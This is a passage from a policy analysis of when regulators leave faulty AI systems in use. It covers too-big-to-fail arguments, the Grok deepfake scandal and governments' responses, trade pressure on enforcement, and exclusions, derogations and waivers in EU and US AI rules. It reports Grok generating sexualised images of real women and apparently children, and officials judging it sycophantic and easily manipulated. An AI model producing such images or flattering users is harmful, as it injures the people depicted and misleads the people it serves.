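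Other figures suggest that prosecutors were lenient with companies generally. They charged individuals in 23 of the 66 settlements with financial institutions between 2001 and 2014, or 35%, compared with 34% of all 306 corporate settlements in those years. If prosecutors spared managers mainly because their companies were important to the economy, the rate for financial institutions should have been lower. The comparison is rough because some financial institutions are small and the data leave out cases that prosecutors dropped.

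Prosecutors also became bolder. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions and paid $8.9 billion, despite French warnings of a possible systemic crisis. Its shares rose more than 3% the next morning. Either the warnings were exaggerated or the negotiations had removed the most dangerous parts of the penalty. Either way, officials convicted a very large bank without closing it.

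*Too big to fail, too big to jail*, a study of the HSBC money-laundering case, points out that the risk to the financial system comes from punishing institutions, so that risk does not explain why individuals escape prosecution. Similarly, an AI regulator could charge a manager who hid test results without taking the model away from its users. This could deter future faults, but it would not fix the existing one. Whereas a bank can stop laundering money and keep its branches open, an AI model's fault may be inseparable from the service people need.

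### The OpenAI backstop debate

The idea that an AI company might become too big to fail caused a political row in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for loans to buy data centre chips. Taxpayers would then cover some of the losses if OpenAI could not repay its lenders. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar answered "Exactly", according to a letter to OpenAI from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

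Friar soon withdrew the remark, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout. Officials told Bloomberg Government that the idea was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Warren was not reassured. An earlier letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), had warned that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualised revenue was $20 billion. In October 2025 it had also asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid parts for data centres. These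 facts show that OpenAI wanted public money for its industry, but they are weak evidence that it planned to become too big to fail, because a company that simply expected demand to grow might have done the same.

Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout ever comes. Investors feel safer, and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support for AI if they fear a stock market crash. This resembles the soft budget constraint, because the expectation of help changes behaviour before anyone needs it. But Leicht doubts that the US government would bail OpenAI out, because the company has few employees compared with the carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009, other companies could use its data centres, and a bailout would be unpopular.

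Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* quotes a simpler reason from Sacks: "If one fails, others will take its place." If this is true, D is low and officials should find it fairly easy to withdraw one company's unsafe model. But customers need time to move to a competitor, and rival models may share the same fault. Lutnick's early exemption for infrastructure defenders suggests officials did not expect every user to find a replacement easily.

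Regulatory forbearance differs from a bailout, because a bankrupt developer's models could keep running under a new owner, while a profitable developer could lose its best model to a safety order. Still, a government can help a company by relaxing its rules instead of giving it money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, who are campaigning against the industry, call this a "covert" bailout in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, using a term from the law professor Cheryl Block. Their example is a White House request in November 2026 that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, which the White House described as an update to ageing rules. Whatever the motive, a limit on liability would reduce what a developer loses when its model causes harm.

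Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft House resolution from October 2026 that opposes extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" for companies that an AI crash pushes towards bankruptcy. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies to this promise too, because a resolution passed in good times would not stop a later Congress from providing that help in a crisis.

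### When forbearance is the right choice

A regulator that leaves a dangerous system in use may be making the best decision available. In the worked example, continued use is cheapest whenever the monthly chance of an accident is below 0.75%. Disruption can also cause deaths, as in the earlier example of the hospital assistant that sorts emergency patients.

A weak finding strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose the 2% monthly risk exists only if a disputed test is right, and the official thinks there is a one in four chance that it is. The expected monthly risk falls to 0.5%. Continued use then has an expected cost of $150 million over three months, compared with $210 million for the restriction and $1.8 billion for withdrawal. The official should repeat the test before doing anything drastic. A severe penalty can destroy a company before the courts finish reviewing its case, as happened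 to Arthur Andersen.

Leniency may also bring better information. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should usually start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company refuses to cooperate. Companies that expect fair treatment are more likely to report their own faults. But the approach works best if the company believes the regulator might actually use the harshest measure. That is hard to believe when the system is critical, unless its users have prepared a substitute.

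The case for forbearance also depends on the repair being finished on schedule. The example assumed that the repair would take three months whether or not the regulator withdrew the system, but a developer loses money every day its system is off the market, so it has a strong reason to hurry. Anthropic trained its new classifier within three weeks while Fable 5 was offline. Tesla's cars stayed on the road, and the federal review of its Autopilot update is in its third year. The faults were very different, so the comparison proves little by itself. But if forbearance lets a three-month repair take a year, the expected cost of continued use in the example rises from $600 million to $2.4 billion, which is more than the $1.8 billion cost of a prompt withdrawal and a three-month repair.

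## Trade threats, defence contracts and the findings against Grok

Officials deciding whether to act on a safety finding usually think first of the disruption to the system's users, but a foreign government can also threaten tariffs or visa bans if they act against one of its companies. Several governments faced this possibility in January 2026, when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing sexualised images of real people, including children. That same month, the Pentagon announced that it would soon adopt Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

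### What Grok produced

xAI had built Grok into X, Musk's social network, where users could ask it in a public post to edit a photograph. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the flood began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs.

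The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Euronews (2026) reported a rate of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January. At that rate, the nine-day total would be about 1.4 million, which roughly agrees with the first estimate.

The number of images showing children is less certain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites CCDH's figure of 23,000 and describes the images as child sexual abuse material. CCDH extrapolated that figure from a sample of 20,000 images, and not every sexualised image that appears to show a child meets the legal definition. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that a study by the research group AI Forensics found that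 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but the study relied on another AI model to estimate their ages.

Even so, the evidence was much stronger than for most faults in AI systems. Grok was producing roughly two sexualised images a second, so officials did not need thousands of test prompts to find the fault, as they might with a rare one.

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, limiting it to paying subscribers. Virginia's attorney general later argued that this "simply made that generation profitable" (HeadTopics, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). A week after that restriction, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Euronews, *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, 2026). On 16 January, Reuters could still get Grok to make such images privately,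 according to Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026).

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's own website, which xAI removed after reporters asked about them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* notes that the site does not show when images were made, so some may predate the January restrictions. Others had appeared on X only days before WIRED found them.

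### Five governments, one set of findings

| Government | First formal steps in 2026 | Legal basis | Demand | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | 2020 regulation on online services | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes | Lifted the block on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes | Lifted the block on 23 January |
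| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 | Evidence of how X assesses and removes illegal content | Open in October, with no findings |
| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | State laws on deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Stop making and spreading the images, and report on progress within five days | No known lawsuit or penalty |
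| European Union | Opened an investigation on 26 January | Digital Services Act | Evidence of how X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok | Undecided in December |

Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January. It then blocked Grok because the measures the companies described in their replies relied mainly on users to report harmful images. Both Asian governments restored access after X promised better safeguards. X stayed available during the blocks, so they caused little disruption.

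Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it, so Ofcom must prove that X's assessment or measures were inadequate, not just that illegal images existed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. In February, Ofcom (2026) warned that the law sets a high bar for such orders and said it would not request them routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

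The Act covers images that users share with each other or find through a search, but generally not illegal images that a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom could therefore investigate X but not how the separate Grok app created such images. xAI restricted the app anyway after talks with the regulator. According to Ofcom, the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothing and later barred British users from making or viewing pornography with the app's image generator. A regulator can evidently secure some changes that it has no power to order, but it cannot penalise the company for reversing them.

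Ofcom found that some accounts on X could see pornography without proving their age. X fixed the fault, and in October Ofcom set aside the part of its case about protecting children from pornography. It is still investigating X's handling of illegal content.

The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep all its internal documents about Grok. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, and to send the Commission an extra assessment before launching a feature that could critically affect those risks. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the second duty among those under investigation.

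Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A missing assessment may be easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard. Vergnolle also examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, and concluded that every version of Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. Regulators could use this conclusion against any claim by X that Grok is a separate service.

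The Commission could have used interim measures or binding commitments before reaching a final decision (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*), but it does not appear to have used either. The EU's December ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes gives officials a more direct rule to enforce against Grok, but it came too late to cover what Grok did in January.

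California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied partly on a deepfake law that had been in force for two weeks. He welcomed xAI's first changes but said their effect was unclear (CalMatters, *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes*, 2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to attract users to a product that was behind its competitors. The company told Rankin that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused Grok (*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026).

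None of the five governments in the table has announced a fine over the images. But in the documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### The Pentagon adopts Grok

On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at SpaceX's launch site in Texas that Grok would join Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's networks later that month. The Pentagon had chosen Grok before the scandal. It awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and announced on 22 December that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Officials went ahead even though the findings in January gave them a reason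 to reconsider.

The safety checks the Pentagon described in December mainly concerned data security. Grok would operate at "Impact Level 5", a security rating for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The rating covers how well a system protects data from intruders and reveals little about whether a model gives false or abusive answers. Hegseth's AI strategy, released on the day of the Texas speech, called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to look for rare failures. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results from testing Grok's behaviour.

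The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for civilian agencies, agreed in September 2025 to offer them Grok for 42 cents per agency. GSA tests the models it considers for its own AI platform, USAi. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that GSA officials thought Grok was too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the agency's head had warned the White House. If the report is accurate, GSA officials had serious doubts about Grok while another part of the government was expanding its use.

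Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon contract in September 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In February 2026 xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems. Warren wrote to Hegseth again in March, asking what assurances xAI had given about Grok's safeguards and whether the Pentagon had checked them.

The image findings showed that xAI had released a popular feature without an obvious safeguard, which is a good reason for any buyer to test its other products carefully. They did not prove that Grok was unfit for summarising military documents, which involves no photo editing. In January, the Pentagon could have waited for those tests with little disruption, because its staff did not yet rely on Grok.

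### How a foreign government raises the price of enforcement

The main American tool for trade disputes of this kind is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign rules that seem unreasonable or discriminatory and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump told officials to consider such measures against foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies, and to review whether EU or British policies encouraged censorship. That August, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that discriminated against American technology.

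The pressure increased after the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading blue ticks, poor advertising records and limits on researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern Grok's images. The Trade Representative responded by naming European companies, including SAP and Spotify, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States.

A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission president criticises X over spread of deepfakes* links his ban to the fine. The department also barred Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, which published its estimate of Grok's images a month later. Visa bans can therefore put pressure on people who gather evidence as well as on officials.

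Threats like these raise the expected cost of an order even when nobody depends on the AI system. Suppose a regulator believes that an order has a 5% chance of provoking tariffs that would cost local exporters €10 billion. The expected cost is €500 million, and it falls on companies that may never have used the system. A ready substitute for the system would reduce the disruption from an order but not the cost of the tariffs. The government making the threat also loses little if the threat works.

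Some regulators are more exposed to trade pressure than others. The European Commission both negotiates trade agreements and enforces the DSA, so the commissioner responsible for exports can argue against a fine before the Commission imposes it. Ofcom is independent of the British ministers who negotiate with the United States, although those ministers can ask Parliament to change Ofcom's powers.

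### Which decisions the pressure changed

The clearest documented effect of trade pressure comes from Canada. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and two days later the Canadian government dropped the tax, saying it wanted to restart the talks. But a government can give up a tax more easily than it can ignore evidence that a product is harming children.

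In September 2025, according to Reuters, the Commission postponed a fine on Google over its advertising business after the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. This is good evidence that trade concerns can delay a decision, but it gives little reason to think they can stop one.

No public evidence shows that American pressure changed any decision about Grok. The Commission opened its investigation a month after the visa bans, so the bans did not deter it. The case has been open for ten months, but some DSA proceedings against TikTok and large pornography sites have lasted for years, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The EU postponed its main AI Act deadlines during the same period of pressure, but European companies had also asked for a delay.

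The timing of events in the autumn suggests that American pressure may have influenced regulators, but it proves little. On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine in the EU's General Court, and three weeks later Ofcom narrowed its own case. But Ofcom's stated reason was that X had fixed an age-check fault, and the American filing concerned a different law in a different jurisdiction. In July, two months before the Justice Department applied, the Commission had accepted X's proposals for correcting the faults behind the fine, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

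### Whether the rules single out American companies

Brett Shumate of the Justice Department accused the Commission of trying to control "American engines of innovation and economic growth", according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. American officials also describe the DSA as censorship. They argue in part that the law's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, many of which are American. A platform may also find it simpler to apply European rules everywhere, which would affect what Americans can post.

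Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU enforces its law objectively and has a right to protect its citizens. The fines under the DSA so far support his claim of objectivity. Two Chinese retailers, AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), account for 86% of the €870 million total. However, three fines are a small sample, and American companies have received much larger fines under EU competition law.

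The free speech argument is weaker for Grok's images than for most content. American law also bans child sexual abuse material, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. Three American states have taken action against Musk's companies over Grok's images.

### How far the cases are comparable

Indonesia and Malaysia got results within weeks, while Britain and the EU still have no decision. The difference in legal powers is a simpler explanation than American pressure, because Indonesia was negotiating its own tariff agreement with Washington when it blocked Grok. The two Asian governments could block a service first and negotiate afterwards, whereas Ofcom and the Commission must prove that X neglected its duties and be ready to defend their decisions in court. X's changes in mid-January also made the European cases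 less urgent.

A fairer test of American influence would compare cases under the same law, such as the Commission's proceedings against X and Temu. Even that comparison would be rough, because Temu's case concerned illegal goods and rested on different evidence.

The Grok case is also weak evidence of how governments treat a critical system. Few people in any of these countries needed its image editor, and users could still turn to other chatbots while Grok was blocked. The Pentagon may come to depend on Grok, but a European order blocking it in Europe would not remove it from American military networks. The order would affect the Pentagon mainly if it forced xAI to change the model for everyone or cost the company so much money that it cut back its work.

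## Exclusions, derogations and waivers in civilian AI rules

If a European army adopted Grok, its use would fall outside the EU AI Act, so no regulator could use the Act to make the army stop, however strong the evidence against the model. The Commission could still act against Grok on the civilian market. Exclusions of this kind are the broadest legal way to keep a system in use despite a safety finding. Derogations, postponements and waivers are narrower, and somebody usually has to justify them.

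### Systems used only for defence or national security

Article 2(3) of the *EU AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as defence ministries. It also covers a system based abroad if Europeans use only its results, and only for these purposes, for example when an American company analyses satellite images for the Danish army.

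Recital 24 in the Council of the European Union's version of the AI Act justifies excluding military and national security systems on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force and other military activities. These reasons are stronger for a targeting system than for software that schedules an army's truck repairs, but the exclusion covers both.

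The exclusion prevents an official from enforcing a safety finding, however dangerous the system is. It applies without anyone having to request, explain or renew it. The army may have its own rules for accepting risk, but a market surveillance authority cannot enforce them.

### A system that moves from an army to the police

Suppose that in 2031, when all the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an army has a system that compares faces in recorded drone footage with a list of enemy fighters. In a test, it wrongly matches one innocent person in 50. As long as only the army uses the system, the Act gives no civilian regulator any power over it.

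After a riot, the army lends the system to the police for two weeks. Under Recital 24, even temporary use for law enforcement brings a military system within the Act, and the police must make sure it complies. The market surveillance authority could now order the police to stop using the system because of the same test result, although the army could keep using its own copy.

If the manufacturer had sold the system to both the army and the police from the start, it would have had to make the system comply with the Act, although the army's use would still have been excluded. When an army buys a civilian system and uses it for defence, that use is also excluded, even if the army doesn't change the software.

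Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. Here the main text supports the recital, because Article 2(3) excludes a system only "in so far" as its use is military or related to national security. Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than the law. The army may have classified its test results, in which case neither the police nor the regulator would know about the false matches.

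### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. According to its *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not expressly regulate markets. It therefore gives officials little help in taking a product off sale, but it requires governments to control how AI affects people's rights.

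The convention's exclusion for national security is wider than the EU's. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes Article 3.2 as a "blanket exemption" for activities related to national security, whoever carries them out. "Related to" is a looser test than the AI Act's "exclusively for". If the police in the example were searching for both rioters and terrorists, the AI Act would still apply because of the mixed purpose, but a government could argue that the convention did not. Separate clauses exclude national defence and most research before release.

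A government that relies on Article 3.2 must still respect international human rights law. The older European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so a person whom the system wrongly identified could still bring a human rights case. Within the EU, the AI Act's narrower exclusion will probably matter more in practice, because the Act is expected to be the main law through which the EU implements the AI convention, according to an EU document on EU Monitor.

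### When national security does not end review

A government might avoid the AI Act's rules by labelling ordinary policing or border control as national security, which the Act excludes. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society groups fear this, partly because member states have no common definition of national security. An earlier judgment of the EU Court of Justice suggests that courts would not automatically accept the label.

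La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, challenged French rules that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications and locations. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the records served national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in October 2020. Its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) confirms that EU law forbids governments to require such general and indiscriminate retention, even to safeguard national security.

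The governments had claimed an exclusion, but the Court allowed something closer to a derogation, for a state that faces a serious threat to its national security. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU rules bulk data collection by EU national agencies illegal*, the state must still limit data retention to what is strictly necessary in extent and time. A court or independent body must also be able to review the order.

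The judgment distinguished between what a state does itself and what it makes private companies do. A security agency that collects data with its own equipment may be outside EU law, but an order to a telecoms company is not. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act wrongly ignores this distinction by excluding national security uses "regardless of the type of entity" involved, and that the Court's case law should prevail.

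This argument is plausible, but the Court was interpreting an older electronic privacy law that did not contain those words, and the EU's legislators may be free to give a new law a narrower scope. No case on Article 2(3) appears to have reached the Court.

The judgment's effect on data protection is more certain. If a security agency makes a telecoms company run an AI system on its customers' records, EU data protection law can still apply even if the AI Act does not. A national authority might then use the kind of power that Italy used against ChatGPT. It would have no power over a system that only detects tanks in satellite images, because that system processes no personal data.

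The Court also defined national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and distinguished it from the general risk of crime and unrest. Police work to identify shoplifters clearly falls outside that definition. Many real cases will be harder to classify because security agencies and police forces work together and often share tools.

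Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build systems only for national security, since a system also sold to the police must comply with the AI Act anyway. If so, the exclusion would matter less in practice for small markets. The argument is less convincing for a large army that can pay for its own system.

### The Article 46 derogation, step by step

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. This is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 46 allows a system to enter service before the check is complete.

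Suppose that in 2029 a test reveals that an AI system protecting Portugal's electricity grid from overloads reacts too slowly when a power station fails. The developer retrains it, and the new version passes the same test. However, the retraining is a substantial modification, so the new version needs a new conformity assessment before it can replace the dangerous one, and the assessment will take three months.

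The grid operator can ask Portugal's market surveillance authority to authorise the new version in the meantime. The authority needs "exceptional reasons" of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of "key industrial and infrastructural assets". An electricity grid fits the last of these well. This ground lets a regulator cite economic dependence without having to claim that lives are at stake.

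An authorisation covers a specific system in one country for a limited period while the assessment continues. Article 46 sets no maximum length and does not mention renewals, so a slow assessment could prolong the authorisation considerably. The provider must complete the assessment "without undue delay", but the article sets no specific deadline.

Most importantly, the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 therefore relaxes the procedure but not the safety standard. Portugal could use it to authorise the repaired version early, but not the faulty version once the finding had shown that it broke the accuracy rules. The authority would have to reach its conclusion before the full assessment was finished, so it might be fairly confident that the developer had fixed the reported fault but know little about whether retraining had introduced a rare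 new one.

Portugal must then inform the Commission and the other member states. They have 15 calendar days to object, and if nobody does, the authorisation counts as justified. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation is unlawful or the system does not comply, the Commission consults Portugal, hears the companies involved and makes the final decision. If it rejects the authorisation, Portugal must withdraw it. Article 46 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend the authorisation in the meantime.

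Police and civil protection authorities can start using a specific system without prior authorisation in an urgent situation involving exceptional reasons of public security, or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. For example, during a flood, a civil protection agency might use an unassessed system to predict which bridges will collapse. The authority must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. The Act is stricter about police use of live facial recognition in public places. Under Recital 35, police who start using it urgently must request authorisation within 24 hours.

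If the authority refuses, the agency must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results. This prevents officials from benefiting later from unauthorised use, but it cannot reverse actions they have already taken, such as ordering an evacuation based on the system's prediction about a bridge.

Article 46 does not cover AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, for which only the exceptions in each product's own law apply. If the hospital assistant that sorts emergency patients counts as a medical device, its maker would have to seek an exception under medical device law. No authorisation under Article 46 appears to be public, and nobody has much reason to request one yet, because the requirements that a conformity assessment checks are not yet in force.

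### Postponement as relief

Those requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. Nine days before that date, the EU published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that postponed them. A postponement works like a derogation for a whole class of systems, except that no authority examines the systems first and their developers make no commitments in return.

The Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of their providers and users. The requirements include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

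| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and sorting emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amended Act also gives more lasting relief to high-risk systems that companies put on the market before the relevant new date. The high-risk rules apply to these systems only after a significant change in their design. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, one lawful sale is enough to protect later sales of the same model. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design for years without meeting the high-risk rules. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

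The Act had a similar rule for older systems before the Omnibus, but the postponement lets many more systems qualify, because the rule can now cover any listed system launched in the extra 16 months. Read literally, the rule also exempts these systems from the ordinary enforcement procedure described earlier, except where they breach the bans on prohibited practices. Regulators could still use other laws, such as those on medical devices and personal data.

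This rule could discourage thorough repairs. Suppose a safety finding reveals a fault that only a redesign would fix properly. The redesign would make the system subject to all the high-risk duties, whereas a small patch might not. The developer would then have a reason to choose the patch to avoid the cost of compliance, even if it works less well.

The EU's main argument for delay is that the rules were not ready to be applied. The recitals cite delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities, as well as higher compliance costs than expected. Without an agreed way to measure accuracy, two careful companies that must make their systems "accurate" could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Enforcement would also have been uneven, because most member states were late in naming their contact points.

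The argument against the delay is that these systems already make decisions about people. For at least another 16 months, the Act will not require their developers to keep the logs that investigators need or to build in human oversight. The EU and its member states caused much of the problem by being late, and companies that prepared on time have gained little from it. Under the recitals, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready this time, but if it fails, companies will have an equally good case for another postponement.

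The Omnibus postponed the duties that depend least on technical standards, such as keeping logs, along with the rest. Starting those duties on the original date might have been a better compromise.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports Anton Leicht's view that repeated delays show the AI Act has faltered and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Omnibus only partly supports this view. It delayed the rules on high-risk uses but did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the powers that matter most for frontier developers.

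The Omnibus also narrowed the Act by removing machinery, such as factory robots, from its direct requirements. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028. The Omnibus also excludes AI used solely for convenience, automation or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

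### The rules for US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for the US government's own use of AI. This memorandum from the White House budget director, usually called M-25-21, can force an agency to stop using a product, but it does not regulate private companies.

The memorandum excludes AI that forms part of a "national security system", a legal category that covers intelligence, weapons and military command but not routine office work such as payroll. Because the exclusion depends on what a system does, the Pentagon's administrative AI can still be subject to the memorandum. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the safety practices altogether, though the memorandum encourages them to follow these practices.

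The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health, safety or access to government services. Having a person approve each decision does not take a system out of this category. An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

- test it before use and plan how to reduce its risks
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
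- monitor it for problems
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people a way to appeal against its decisions, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

The person who accepts the risk must also sign the effects assessment, so an agency cannot easily claim later that nobody was responsible.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and they had to "safely discontinue" any system that did not comply. This is a stronger default than the AI Act's, because an agency must stop using a system that lacks a required test or appeal process, even if nobody has proved that the system is dangerous.

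An agency can avoid some or all of the practices in three ways:

| Route | What the agency must show | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification as not high-impact | The system's output is not a principal basis for significant decisions | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer if the use is on the list of presumed high-impact uses | The chief AI officer can revisit the decision; the agency must publish a summary for listed uses |
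| Pilot programme | The trial is limited in scale and duration | The chief AI officer | People can opt out where possible; the practices still apply where practicable |
| Waiver | A requirement would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Annual certification, a report to the budget office within 30 days and a public summary |

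The two grounds for a waiver closely match the reasons for keeping a faulty system in use. The first ground is safety. Suppose an agency uses AI to forecast the spread of wildfires, and the internal reviewer cannot finish before the fire season. Switching off the forecasts could put firefighters in more danger than using them unreviewed. The second ground, "unacceptable" disruption to the agency's own work, is easier to abuse because the memorandum does not define "unacceptable".

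The chief AI officer must base each waiver on a written risk assessment of the particular system and can revoke it at any time. But under the memorandum, the same officer is also expected to "champion" the agency's AI goals, which gives the officer a reason to keep systems running. The annual certification resembles a sunset clause, except that the officer decides whether the waiver continues, with no limit on the number of years. The memorandum also does not require a compensating measure, such as extra monitoring in place of a missing test.

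### What agencies did when the deadline came

No government-wide count of waivers appears to exist. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which draws on questions to 28 agencies, describes only one waiver in use. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department did not need the waiver because it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

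Most agencies did not mention waivers in their public lists of AI uses. This does not prove that they granted none, because an agency without waivers is supposed to say so publicly. Some agencies may also have decided to grant waivers sparingly. The National Archives, for example, allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

Agencies reclassified systems more often than they disclosed waivers. The Energy Department decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were not high-impact after all, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These decisions may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for an important decision. But reclassification is an easier way to avoid the required practices, because it exempts a system from all of them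 and, unlike a waiver, needs no annual certification.

The deadline caused some systems to stop. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. It reported on its compliance for the remaining 90, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. A fixed date can make agencies act, but these examples don't show what the agencies lost by stopping, and they may have given up mainly the systems they needed least.

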